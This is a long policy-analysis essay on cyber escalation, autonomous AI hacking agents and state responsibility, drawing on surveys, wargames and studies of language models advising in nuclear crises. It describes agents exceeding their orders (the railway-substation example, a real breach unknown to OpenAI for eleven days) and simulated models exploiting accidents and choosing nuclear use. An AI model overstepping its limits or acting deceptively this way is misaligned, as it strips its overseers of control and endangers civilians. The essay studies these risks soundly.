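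In survey experiments, Kreps and Schneider (2019) asked Americans how their country should respond to attacks that did the same damage by different means. Hedgecock and Sukin report in *Responding to Uncertainty* (2023) that support for retaliation was lower when the attack was a cyber operation. They add that the reason is unclear, because cyber and conventional terrorism have similar psychological effects.

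However, Leal and Musgrave found that support for severe retaliation rises steadily the more severe people judge an attack to be, with "no bright line" between mild and severe attacks, according to The World's *Ladder Theory Part II* (2022). A government therefore cannot count on its public to tolerate every cyberattack below some fixed level. In another survey, of 800 people recruited online, about 52 percent chose to de-escalate, 30 percent chose a minor diplomatic or economic step, and 18 percent wanted an escalatory offensive response, according to The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018). The results matched what the survey's designers had seen in wargames.

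#### An apparent contradiction

Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, seem to have found the opposite. They asked 735 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to respond to an imagined attack in Somalia in which four American soldiers and eight civilians were casualties. Some cadets read about a cyberattack and others about an armed attack. The attacker also varied between Iran's army, an insurgent group sponsored by Iran, and insurgents with no named sponsor. Of the cadets who read about a cyberattack, 40.7 percent chose to escalate, compared with 5.0 percent of those who read about an armed attack.

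The difference is so large partly because of how the study defines escalation. A reply counts if it crosses a threshold that the attacker had not crossed, for example by answering a cyberattack with bombs. Answering bombs with bombs against the same enemy doesn't count. If Iran's army attacked with physical weapons, no reply on the list could count as escalation, because none was more severe. Sukin and Hedgecock acknowledge the problem and show that the cadets' choices still differed from random picks.

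The share of cadets who wanted any physical force matters more for the risk of war. It was one third after the cyberattack, and the study's regression results imply that it was about 27 percentage points higher after the armed attack, at roughly 60 percent. By this measure, the cadets fit Kreps and Schneider's finding, because they were much less likely to use physical force after a cyberattack than after an armed attack that did the same harm. They were also less likely to choose the most severe option, a physical attack on a state.

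Even so, a third of the cadets were willing to answer a cyberattack with physical force, which is a large share of future officers. Most were within two years of becoming junior officers, who may advise on such decisions but seldom make them. The cadets also didn't have to face the enemy's response to their choices.

#### Wargames

Wargames let players argue with colleagues for hours before they decide. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer had 580 players in 115 teams act as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a crisis over disputed territory. The researchers randomly gave each team a cyberattack it could use against the rival's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), a weakness in its own NC3, both, or neither.

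Teams with vulnerable nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) did not rush to use their nuclear weapons before they lost control of them, although many scholars had feared that a state in that position would. The riskiest behaviour came from teams that trusted their own cyber weapon too much and launched more aggressive campaigns against the rival's nuclear forces. Some teams responded to their own vulnerability by letting lower-level commanders or automatic systems launch nuclear weapons, which makes an accidental launch more likely.

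This result only partly supports those who expect restraint. A cyberattack may not provoke its victim much, but being able to launch one can make the attacker bolder, and that effect would not show up in a count of victims' responses.

### Why states might hold back

Doubt about who attacked is the most familiar explanation for restraint. A government that retaliates against the wrong country has committed an unprovoked attack. Even a government that is sure may be unable to publish its proof without revealing how it spies, and if it withholds the proof, other countries may believe the accused. But doubt cannot explain every case, since Sukin and Hedgecock cite research on the Gulf states which found that governments chose to save face and calm things down even when they were confident who had attacked them. Deniability can also provoke a harsher reply, because a victim may conclude that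 a mild one will not stop an enemy who can attack with little effort and deny it.

The effects of most operations are also slow, limited or reversible. The outage at the smaller Polish heat plant ended long before investigators confirmed that it was sabotage, and by then a military response would have been hard to justify. But according to an article in War on the Rocks, limited damage reduces the consequences attackers expect as well as the harm to victims, so it may encourage more attacks even as it keeps responses mild.

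Physical war is much more expensive than a cyber operation, which gives a leader under pressure another way to respond. Valeriano and Jensen give the example of Turkey, which shot down a Russian warplane and then suffered denial-of-service attacks on its state banks and government websites instead of missile strikes on its bases. The activist network Anonymous claimed some of those attacks, however, so they may not have been Russian retaliation. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump called off an air strike and the United States reportedly attacked Iranian military computers. But Trump said he had cancelled the strike because it would have killed about 150 people, so he might have cancelled it even without a cyber option.

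A reply in kind is also often slow, because a government needs access to the attacker's networks and may not have it when it wants to respond. If it does have access, using it to retaliate may mean losing a source of intelligence.

Talks between rivals may also have helped prevent escalation. In 2015 the United States and China agreed to limit the hacking of companies for commercial gain, and in 2016 the Obama administration used a channel created for nuclear emergencies to warn Moscow about interference in the American election. War on the Rocks describes an unspoken form of bargaining in which states learn each other's limits from experience and stay within them. It is hard to tell how much of the restraint comes from talking, because states that want to avoid war are also more likely to set up ways to talk.

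The experiments help to separate these explanations. Some of Sukin and Hedgecock's cadets knew that Iran's army was responsible, and Kreps and Schneider held the damage constant, yet people favoured less force after a cyberattack than after other kinds of attack. People seem to tolerate an attack somewhat more when it is carried out by cyber means. Leal and Musgrave's results suggest that this tolerance can disappear when the attack is severe.

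### The hard cases

#### Gaza, 2019

On 5 May 2019 Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas's cyber unit, which had attempted an attack on Israeli targets. Healey and Jervis call the bombing the main publicly known case of a physical response to cyberattacks.

The strike is poor evidence that a cyberattack can start a war between states. It came during two days of heavy fighting in which Palestinian militants fired hundreds of rockets and Israel bombed many other targets. Israel said it had already stopped the cyberattack when it bombed the building. Hamas is not a state and had no air force to retaliate with. The case does show that a state at war may treat enemy hackers as military targets, as the United States had done in 2015 when it killed Junaid Hussain, an Islamic State hacker, in Syria.

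#### Ukraine since 2022

Many people expected Russia to open its invasion of Ukraine with devastating cyberattacks. Less than two months into the war, *The Cyber-Escalation Fallacy* (Lonergan, 2022) argued that the negligible role of cyberattacks should surprise nobody. Valeriano, in an opinion piece on cyber restraint, said Russia had only tried to disrupt and spy on its enemy. That description leaves out Russian hackers' attack on Viasat and their use of wipers against Ukrainian organisations. In December 2023, hackers wiped servers at Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, and about 24 million customers lost service, some of them for days.

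None of this can show whether cyberattacks cause wars, because the war was already under way. Russia was firing missiles at Ukraine's cities, so Ukraine had little reason to treat the loss of a phone network as an escalation. Attacks that affected NATO members are a better test. The Viasat attack cut off civilians in several member countries, and the sabotage of December 2025 hit Poland's energy sector directly. Western governments publicly blamed Russia for both, and none responded with force.

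Some scholars suggest that a state can use a cyber operation in a crisis to signal that it wants to calm things down. Fischerkeller argues in the Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* (2022) that no direct experience supports this and that such an operation could have the opposite effect. According to the Atlantic Council, there is little sign from events in Ukraine that either side read the other's cyber operations as an offer of restraint.

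#### The wars of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, four days after Israel began bombing Iran, a group called Predatory Sparrow said it had destroyed data at Bank Sepah, an Iranian state bank. The next day it took about $90 million in cryptocurrency from the Iranian exchange Nobitex and sent it to addresses where nobody could recover it. Many analysts link the group to Israel, which has not acknowledged any connection. Iran was already firing missiles at Israeli cities, so it is impossible to tell whether any of its later attacks were a response to the cyberattacks.

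The United States has been more open about its own operations. When American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, President Trump credited American "expertise" with turning off most of the lights in Caracas. General Dan Caine, the most senior American military officer, said Cyber Command had helped to clear the way for the raid. Neither said how much of the blackout was due to hacking and how much to bombs. Caine also said Cyber Command and Space Command acted first when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. In March, Handala, a group that researchers link to Iranian intelligence, claimed to have wiped devices at Stryker, an American maker of medical equipment. Stryker confirmed a global disruption to its systems.

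In these conflicts, governments had already decided to use force, and cyber operations either supported it or retaliated for it. This fits the claim that cyberattacks seldom start wars, but fits less well with the idea that they replace physical force. If a blackout makes a raid safer for the troops, a president may be more willing to order it, much as the players in Schneider's wargame took more risks when they trusted their cyber weapon.

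### The attacks that nobody has carried out

The main weakness of all this evidence is that it includes no attacks of the most destructive kind. Suppose that none of the 433 incidents in the current dataset led to an armed reply. If they were a fair sample of future operations, we could be 95 percent confident that the risk per operation was below about 0.7 percent. But only about 46 of the incidents caused serious damage, so for operations like those we could only be confident that the risk was below about 6 percent. The dataset has no attacks that score seven or more, which cause lasting national damage or deaths, so we can't use this method to set an upper limit on their risk.

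In *Thresholds in Cyberspace*, Schneider (2020) lists violent cyberattacks and attacks on nuclear command systems as having an uncertain place on the ladder of escalation. She also identifies a difficulty for the United States, which wants its rivals to treat its routine cyber operations as too minor to justify violence but to believe that a major cyberattack on Americans would bring severe punishment. It is unclear whether rivals will keep holding both beliefs, since no agreed line separates routine operations from major attacks.

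There is also little evidence from the most dangerous circumstances. Buchanan and Cunningham, in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), point out that great powers had not faced each other in a military crisis for two decades, and that surveys and simulations with American participants reproduce such a crisis poorly. Healey and Jervis expect cyber operations to relieve pressure in calm periods but to be destabilising in an acute crisis. When war already seems likely, a surprise cyberattack may look most useful at the start of the fighting, and the victim may no longer see an intrusion as a minor provocation.

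The operations that did take place are not a fair sample either, because states chose them partly to avoid provoking a war. Obama's classified order on cyber operations was meant to keep their effects non-lethal and limited. The New York Times reported in 2011 that his officials had considered and rejected a cyberattack on Libya's air defences, partly for fear of setting a precedent. The newspaper later reported on Nitro Zeus, a plan to disable Iran's air defences, communications and parts of its power grid if nuclear diplomacy failed and war followed. The United States never carried it out. The journalist Bob Woodward quotes Trump telling an adviser in 2017 that "you and your cyber" would get him into a war.

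Those who expect restraint can reply that this caution is what they mean by restraint. That reasonably describes how governments have behaved, but as a forecast it depends on people continuing to choose operations as carefully. We also cannot infer from the mild responses to the operations they chose how a victim would have responded to Nitro Zeus.

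## How could autonomous agents make escalation more likely?

The evidence of restraint comes from operations that people chose and mostly carried out by hand. AI agents could let states run more and faster operations, while making it harder for victims to work out the attacker's intent. The researchers who coined the term HACCA don't expect this to make governments more willing to start a war on purpose. They worry more about inadvertent escalation, in which an operation disturbs something the attacker didn't know was sensitive.

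### More operations, and more states running them

States have almost always used cyber weapons for small, tactical purposes. Sulmeyer expects that if agents ease the shortage of experts, these weapons will become more strategic, meaning they could change the course of a whole conflict.

Agents could cause escalation that nobody wants by making disruptive operations more common. These operations have usually needed long preparation to achieve one particular effect. If agents remove most of that work, commanders will probably order more operations, including against military networks. Each one carries a small risk of hitting the wrong system or alarming the victim more than the attacker intended, and the overall risk grows with the number of operations.

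Suppose each operation has a 1 in 500 chance of setting off a serious crisis. A state that runs 20 operations a year then has about a 4 percent chance of causing at least one crisis that year. If autonomous agents let it run 400, the chance rises to 55 percent, and the state would have to reduce the risk per operation to 1 in 10,000 to get back to 4 percent. That would be hard with a new kind of weapon. The HACCA paper notes that agents' failures are less well understood than those of ordinary malware, so a state may be too confident that it can predict what its agent will do. It may also deploy the agent despite its doubts because a rival is doing the same.

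The number of attackers could grow too. In an illustrative timeline, which the researchers stress is not a forecast, the first HACCAs cost tens of millions of dollars and only the United States and China can build them. One to three years later, Russia, Iran, North Korea and perhaps some organised criminals have them. Within three to seven years, a technically skilled individual can run one for a few thousand dollars. Newcomers would know less about which systems a nuclear-armed state considers vital, and some would care less about avoiding them. Agents might also imitate another group's language, working hours and methods. If a criminal's agent got into a military network during a crisis, the victim could mistake it for the start of an attack by a rival state.

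However, more operations would not necessarily cause more crises. A state would probably use its extra capacity first on tasks that had not been worth an expert's time, which are likely to be minor. A victim that deals with hundreds of small intrusions may treat each one as routine. Defenders will also have AI, which could find and repair flaws before attackers use them.

Defences will probably improve unevenly, though. Banks and intelligence agencies tend to adopt new tools quickly, while regional utilities and hospitals struggle to follow even today's good practice. The extra attacks may therefore succeed most often against organisations whose failure hurts civilians, and the survey evidence suggests that people tolerate cyberattacks less as the harm grows.

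### Less time to ask what was meant

When both sides use autonomous agents, the speed of their exchanges could cause escalation. If an attacker's agents change their methods faster than people can follow, the defender might allow its own agents to respond without approval. One of those responses could damage something the attacker values, and the attacker's agents could treat it as a new attack. If each round of attack and response takes ten minutes and the two governments need six hours to work out what happened in the first, the agents will have completed 36 rounds by then.

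The US Army used a similar premise for its exercise with industry in April 2026. The scenario was set in 2027, when a crisis in the Indo-Pacific had grown into a cyber war against American military networks. Executives from 14 technology companies and officials from US Cyber Command took part. According to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*, the imaginary adversary used AI to launch "salvo after salvo" of attacks that kept adapting to the Army's defences, arguably too fast for a human defender to keep up.

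Pugh, the Army's cyber adviser, asked afterwards whether the degree of human involvement should depend on the situation. Under heavy attack during a conflict, he said, "perhaps there's a different risk appetite than in normal peacetime". General Eubank of Army Cyber Command said it was unrealistic to tell people to patch faster. His main lesson was that his command needed a "risk acceptance continuum", a policy on how much risk to accept from agents in different circumstances. He also warned that the Army would fall behind if it used AI only to assist people, Axios reported.

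The exercise is not evidence that AI attacks would be too fast for human defenders, because its designers wrote that into the scenario. It was also a seminar, in which each executive suggested how to handle the crisis and officers asked questions. Several of the companies sell AI defences. The officials' remarks are more informative, because they show that the Army is considering giving agents more freedom in war than in peace. This makes sense for a defender that would otherwise lose its networks, but the agents would then have the most freedom when mistakes are most dangerous and the enemy is least likely to forgive them.

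Officials said the exercise was about defence. An agent that disconnects an infected computer in the Army's own network does nothing to the enemy, so it is unlikely to provoke anyone. The risk is greater if a defensive agent may also disable computers that seem to be the source of an attack, because attackers often work through other people's machines.

A government can also let its agents defend at machine speed and still take weeks to decide whether to retaliate. Poland needed more than three months to confirm that the outage at its smaller heat plant was sabotage, and nothing forced it to respond sooner. For most cyberattacks, this is a strong objection to the argument that speed makes escalation more likely. The objection is weaker when delay seems dangerous, as in the first hours of a war or when a government fears for its nuclear forces.

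Leaders may also make poor use of whatever time they have. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis and amplify their blind spots.

### When the victim cannot tell an agent's choice from an order

The limits that human operators set on a cyber operation can also signal to the victim that the attacker is holding back, and an autonomous agent could undermine that signal.

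Two nuclear-armed states, A and B, are fighting over a border district, and B is sending reinforcements there by rail. A wants to slow the trains without widening the conflict.

#### The handler decides

A's agent gets into the railway's network and waits. The handler approves one effect, shutting down the signals on the freight line into the district from midnight until six. At one in the morning, A's ambassador tells B that the disruption will end at six and that A plans nothing further. Passenger trains keep running, and the freight signals come back on at six.

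B is angry, but it has learned that A could have stopped every train and chose not to, and that A ended the disruption when it had promised to. The narrow target, the time limit and the ambassador's message were consistent because the same people decided on all three.

#### The agent decides

This time the handler tells the agent to delay the reinforcements for six hours, damage only railway systems and hurt nobody. The freight signals are well protected, so the agent instead shuts down a substation, which its orders allow because the railway owns it. This stops the passenger trains as well as the freight trains, and an army radar station that draws power from the same substation has to switch to its backup generator.

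It looks to B as if A has cut the power to a radar during a border clash, perhaps to prepare for an air raid. A's ambassador has heard only about the plan to delay freight and sincerely assures B that nothing else is affected, but B can see that this is false.

Suppose government A's agent cuts power in country B by attacking a substation that A did not order it to attack. A explains that the agent chose the target, but a government that had ordered the power cut would probably say the same. Suppose B first thinks there is a 30 percent chance that A gave the order, and that 95 percent of guilty governments and all innocent ones would blame the agent. A's explanation then lowers B's estimate only to 29 percent. The agent's own records would be better evidence. If an innocent government could produce convincing records 80 percent of the time and a guilty one could fake them 20 percent of the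 time, seeing such records would lower the estimate to about 10 percent. But A would have to reveal how its agent works and how it got in, and if the agent had deleted itself, there might be no records.

B has reason to worry even if it believes A. B now knows that A does not closely direct its own weapon, so A's promise that the disruption will end at six is less reliable, even if it is sincere. Conversely, if an agent happens to choose a mild effect, the victim may credit the attacker with restraint that nobody exercised, and expect the same next time.

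An agent that exceeds its limits could carry out an attack without its government's knowledge, just as OpenAI was unaware of the Hugging Face breach. The government might sincerely deny the attack and then have to admit to it.

#### Accidents in a simulated crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) simulated nuclear crises between AI models. The simulation occasionally replaced a model's chosen move with a more aggressive one, and only the model that had made the move knew it was an accident. This happened at least once in 86 percent of the games. Some models then tried to benefit from the accident. One reasoned that its rival did not know the earlier move had been accidental, and so might see its next, deliberate nuclear threat as part of a calculated strategy. A human government might be more honest, but it would also be tempted to exploit such an accident.

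(Some press coverage misreported the 86 percent figure. Jacobs, in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, took it to mean that the models had chosen actions that went beyond their own reasoning.)

#### How much is there to lose?

Governments dealt with ambiguity about intent long before AI agents existed, such as when hackers had unclear ties to a rival state or worms spread further than their makers wanted. The HACCA researchers consider cyber operations a poor way to signal resolve even when people run them. Ambiguity can also help prevent escalation, because a government that wants to avoid war can publicly accept that an agent was to blame, whether or not it believes this.

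These points are persuasive for an outage in peacetime, but less reassuring in the railway example, where B has to decide the same night whether to expect bombers. B's public statements about the agent will not help B decide.

### False information

An agent that plants false intelligence can cause escalation if the victim believes it. If the data shows an enemy preparing to attack, the victim's commanders may fear losing their aircraft on the ground and strike first. If the data hides a real build-up, they may not send reinforcements, and the other side may be tempted to invade. An agent could also provoke a strike when its handler only wanted a delay. For example, an agent told to draw attention away from a convoy might add a nonexistent bomber squadron to the victim's database, because a bigger threat attracts more attention.

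Discovery brings a different danger, because a victim that finds one false entry will also start to doubt true ones. Suppose an air defence command in a crisis estimates a 5 percent chance of a raid each night. Its warning system detects 95 percent of real raids and gives a false alarm on 1 percent of quiet nights. Technicians then find planted data in the system. The command now assumes the system would miss half of all real raids and give a false alarm on 10 percent of quiet nights.

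| What the system shows | Chance of a real raid before the discovery | Chance of a real raid after the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| A warning | 83% | 21% |
| No warning | 0.3% | 2.8% |

The command is now more likely to ignore a real raid, and on nights without a warning it has about ten times as much reason to fear a raid. It might wait for other evidence before acting, or it might disperse its aircraft and let local commanders decide when to fire, so that it no longer depends on the warning system. The other side could see those precautions as preparations for an attack.

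Armed forces compare their sources, so a single planted entry is unlikely to fool them for long. None of the known operations by AI agents planted false intelligence, so this mechanism is hypothetical. It would also depend on unlucky timing, because a victim that finds a false entry during a calm period has time to check everything else.

### Nuclear systems

A state's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system depends on satellites, sensors and communications networks, which increasingly run commercial software. Building a separate set for nuclear forces alone would be expensive, so many also serve conventional forces. Analysts call this sharing entanglement. A state that attacks a rival's conventional forces may therefore damage the rival's nuclear systems without knowing it.

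The United States has found several weaknesses in its own nuclear systems. According to Bruce Blair, a nuclear security researcher, a faulty firewall in the 1990s could have let outsiders send launch orders to missile submarines in the Atlantic. Other flaws, found in the 2010s, could have let attackers disable nuclear weapons or stop their crews from monitoring them. Senior American commanders have nevertheless described the cyber threat to today's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) as "fairly minimal", because much of the equipment is old and has few connections to other systems. Modernisation will probably weaken this protection, since commanders want faster systems that combine data from many sources.

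The HACCA researchers consider three ways an agent's operation could lead to a nuclear crisis, and regard only one as seriously dangerous.

| What the agent attacks | What agents would change | The researchers' assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian systems, such as banks or hospitals | They could disrupt a whole sector more severely | States would probably have time to calm things down |
| Infrastructure such as ports and power grids, with damage like that of a physical attack | They could make the damage greater | A state willing to do this is probably already prepared for a conventional war |
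| Conventional military systems entangled with NC3 | They would make such attacks more frequent and their spread harder to predict | The victim might have no time to find out what the attacker meant |

Escalation could begin with an agent that enters a satellite ground station to disrupt an enemy's artillery communications. If the station also relays warnings of missile launches, defenders who find the agent cannot tell which function it was sent to disrupt. Even if it has damaged nothing, they may conclude that the attacker wants to blind them before destroying their nuclear forces, and feel pressure to use those forces while they still can. A Russian land-based missile takes about 25 minutes to reach the United States, so American leaders who believed an attack had begun would have very little time to check.

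The researchers assume that a state which damages a rival's ports or power grid meant to do so and has prepared for the consequences. This is reasonable when people choose the target, but an autonomous agent acting for a government could disable a grid that the government did not want to attack. Even so, the researchers are probably right to rank this path to escalation below entanglement, because a blackout can do terrible damage but does not force a government to decide within half an hour whether to launch nuclear weapons.

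The risk of escalation also depends on which state sends the agent. The United States and China have intelligence services that can find out which of a rival's systems are connected to its nuclear forces. A state that knows less is more likely to hit one of these systems by accident. But a well-informed state may still be careless. The researchers cite Russia as a state that understands American nuclear systems well but has tolerated a good deal of collateral damage.

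This path can end in nuclear use only if the agent enters an entangled system, the victim discovers it during a crisis, and the attacker fails to explain itself in time. Even then the victim may hold back, as the players with vulnerable NC3 did in Schneider's wargame. Rivals can also talk to each other. The United States and Russia extended their emergency communications link to cyber incidents in 2013, but in late 2024 the Kremlin said the hotline between them was not in use.

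### AI models as advisers

A leader with 25 minutes to interpret an intrusion might ask an AI model for advice. Jacobs reports that Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy researcher at Princeton, thinks extreme time pressure could give military planners stronger incentives to rely on AI. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but a model can still influence those decisions by recommending options. Researchers have studied this by asking models to play governments in a crisis.

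#### Early experiments

The best-known early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024), tested five language models. In each simulation, one model played the leaders of eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 kinds of action, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. Some simulations began in peace, and others with an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models escalated at first, with no predictable pattern, though most actions were peaceful and nuclear attacks were rare. The model that escalated most had not gone through the usual training on human feedback.

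That study had no human players, but *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. The models' aggressiveness depended partly on whether the researchers asked them to simulate a discussion among the players or to state what the team would do.

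*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) argues that users can control much of this behaviour themselves. Elbaum and Panter repeated the peaceful version of Rivera's simulation with a small model with little safety training. Reducing the randomness of its answers almost to zero lowered the average escalation score by 48 percent. Asking it to think about ways to de-escalate lowered the score by 57 percent and eliminated nuclear attacks. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security work are premature.

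The experiment is only weak evidence that the escalation is not fixed. It tested one model ten times under each condition and did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so a country that gave in would have scored well. If 50 words can make a model calmer, others could presumably make it more aggressive, and a government under attack may not ask for calm advice.

#### Payne's nuclear crises

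In Payne's harsher 2026 experiment, three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced an intended action, then secretly chose one that could differ from it. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear attack occurred only three times, and two of those resulted from accidents that the simulation imposed. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the other side. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent backed down only a quarter of the time.

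Deadlines seemed to make escalation much more likely. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. It lost all the games without a deadline and won three quarters of the others. Payne notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. Still, a model that seems restrained when it has plenty of time may be less so when time is short, which is when leaders are most likely to want its advice.

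Some of the aggression also came from the game's design. The briefings described one of the leaders as unpredictable, and some told the models that their opportunity might not come again. The games had no human players for comparison. The 95 percent figure therefore describes how these models behaved in these games and should not be read as the chance that an AI adviser would recommend a nuclear strike.

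#### A much larger test with different results

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models standalone multiple-choice questions and collected about 380,000 answers. In the questions about escalation, every model chose nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time. The models chose to threaten nuclear use much more often, in 8 to 22 percent of answers depending on the model.

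Payne's results differ partly because each of his games contained about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If a model chose to use nuclear weapons 2 percent of the time and its decisions were independent, about 47 percent of such games would include nuclear use. The rest of the difference presumably comes from the models or from the design of the games, in which an opponent could escalate in return and the simulation sometimes made moves more severe.

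The models also gave inconsistent answers. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same escalation question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43 percent of cases. In 24 percent, its answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. An adviser who asked only once would not see this variation. Consistency did not guarantee restraint either, because Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions and also chose nuclear use most often.

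On average, the models also chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use more often when they advised North Korea (31 percent of answers) than when they advised the United States (about 10 percent). The gap could be a bias, or it could reflect real differences in policy between the two states. The study has no expert answers for comparison, so it can't show which results are mistakes.

A model's advice can even depend on the language of the question. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Touchent gave nine models a crisis whose first nine rounds were fixed and asked them to choose only the last move. Some recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

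#### What the simulations can tell a government

Nobody has a good explanation for these results. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran their own wargame between two AI-played nuclear powers and argue that researchers still need to find out what causes the escalation. The referee may contribute to it. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, points out that when a model also decides what happens after each move, its wording shapes the simulated world the players respond to. Matlin thinks no wargame run with language models should inform planning or crisis response unless somebody can audit the evidence that it is safe to use.

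These experiments are weak evidence of how a sabotage agent would behave, because it would choose which computers to attack and would not decide whether to go to war. They are more relevant to how the attacked government would respond. If its AI adviser recommends making a threat as the natural next step, the government could respond faster and more harshly to an intrusion that people would have investigated first. Some models sometimes give such advice, but current evidence does not show whether experienced officials would follow it.

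### How agents could reduce the danger

Agents might also give leaders an alternative to bombing. A cyber operation against a rival's air defences may take months to prepare, so a president who has to respond this week may have only missiles. If an agent could prepare the operation in days and cause damage the attacker can undo, the president would have a less violent option.

Launching cyberattacks with agents reduces violence only when the leader would otherwise have used force. Suppose that in ten crises a leader would have bombed in four and done nothing in six. With agents available, the leader replaces two of the bombings with cyberattacks, but also launches cyberattacks in the six quiet crises. Violence still falls overall if fewer than a third of those six cyberattacks lead to an armed response comparable to a bombing. A third would be very high by the record so far. The argument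 that agents reduce violence is therefore a good one for ordinary operations, but the record contains nothing comparable to a large cyberattack on a nuclear-armed state's forces.

Better intelligence could also reduce the risk of escalation. Just Security expects small agents inside a rival's network to sort through data on the spot and send home only what matters. A government that knew its rival's troops were on a routine exercise would have less reason to prepare for an attack. An agent could also map which military systems are entangled with nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), so that other agents could avoid them. But the agent would have to enter those systems or neighbouring ones to map them, and the rival may find it there and assume that it came to attack.

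The HACCA researchers consider states' own caution the most important restraint on escalation. They see no reason why autonomous agents would weaken it when a state attacks deliberately, and the historical record supports their view.

Caution works less well against the mistakes described here, because a government can hold back only from an attack it knows it is making. In the railway example, nobody in state A decided to cut the power to a radar station. A's last chance to be cautious was when the handler wrote the agent's limits, and by then nobody had asked what else the railway's substations supplied.

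## Who answers for an agent's acts, and what limits have states set?

In the railway example, nobody in state A decided to cut the power to a radar station, yet A would almost certainly have to answer for it. Under the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission finished in 2001, a state is responsible for an act that counts as its own and breaks an obligation it owes to another state. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments accept most of them as a statement of existing law. Using an agent makes little difference to whose act it was, more to whether the act was unlawful, and most to whether a court can punish anyone for it.

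### When the state has to answer

Article 4 makes a state responsible for the acts of its organs, including its armed forces and intelligence services. As Nayak and colleagues point out, this settles most cases quickly, because the rule does not depend on whether a person or a machine carried out a step. If an army handler orders an agent to lock a depot's staff out of their database, the lockout is the state's act, and so is an attack on any target the handler lets the agent choose.

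Under Article 7, a state answers for an organ acting in its official capacity even if the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions. In 1929 an international commission held Mexico responsible for two officers who had tried to extort money from a French citizen and then shot him. It did so because the officers had used their rank and their barracks to commit these acts.

A government would gain little by objecting that Article 7 refers to organs, persons and entities, whereas an AI agent is a piece of equipment. If the agent is equipment, then launching it was the army's act, just as a navy that fires a torpedo is responsible even if the torpedo turns towards the wrong ship.

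A's better defence is that it broke no obligation. Governments disagree about which obligations a cyber operation can break in peacetime. France says that a state violates French sovereignty if it causes effects on French territory by digital means, while Britain denies that sovereignty is a separate rule that a cyber operation can break. If A's agent takes a railway's booking site offline for an hour, the outage is A's act but may not be clearly unlawful.

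Some obligations also require only reasonable care, and A could cite its tests and the limits it had set as evidence of that care. It might also plead force majeure, which excuses a state when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event makes it impossible to meet an obligation. Article 23 denies this excuse to a state that accepted the risk, and after the incidents of 2026 any government would struggle to claim it did not know that agents sometimes exceed their limits.

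States have ruled out such arguments in at least one field. Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches a satellite must pay for any damage it does on the ground, even if the state was not careless. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid C$3 million. The researchers who coined the term HACCA suggest that states consider similar strict liability for high-risk operations by agents. This would end disputes about how careful A had been, but it would not help a victim who couldn't show who had launched the agent, as Canada could with the satellite.

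Nayak and colleagues propose a treaty clause that makes the deploying state responsible whether or not a person took part in the targeting. The clause exempts the state if its control over the system scored above their minimum and the harm came from an action outside the system's programmed limits. This exception would weaken the existing rule on unauthorised acts, under which a state is responsible for a soldier who disobeys orders even if it trained him well. The exception would rarely apply to purely civilian targets, because no system in their study scores high enough against one.

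#### Contractors and companies

A state may be able to avoid responsibility by using a contractor. If a company builds the agent and the army runs it, as the Army plans for ECHOTRIBBLE, Article 4 still applies. If the company runs the operation, the state is responsible when the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control (Article 8), or when the law gives the company governmental powers (Article 5).

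In a 1986 case about American support for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice set a demanding test of "effective control" over the operations in question. Financing, organising and equipping the rebels was not enough, nor was selecting their targets and planning their operation as a whole. A war crimes tribunal later used a looser test of "overall control", but the Commission's commentary follows the stricter one.

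If a ministry tells a contractor to disable a particular port and the contractor's agent does so, the state is responsible because the ministry gave the instruction. If the ministry only supplies the agent and pays the contractor to "put pressure on shipping", a court might find that the state controlled neither the choice of port nor the attack. Article 7 does not automatically apply if the agent exceeds its task. Under the Commission's commentary, responsibility depends on whether the agent's conduct was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it.

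Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) warn in *When AI Agents Attack*, a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe, that contractors, proxies and security firms may be among the first to use offensive agents, which would make it harder to tell a state's operation from a commercial experiment. Dubber and Lazar say governments should never give such agents to proxies, who may lack the discipline and safeguards to contain them. A state also has a duty to take reasonable steps against harmful operations that it knows are running from its territory. This duty covers some contractors, but only if the government knows what they are doing, and even OpenAI took eleven days to learn what its own agents were doing.

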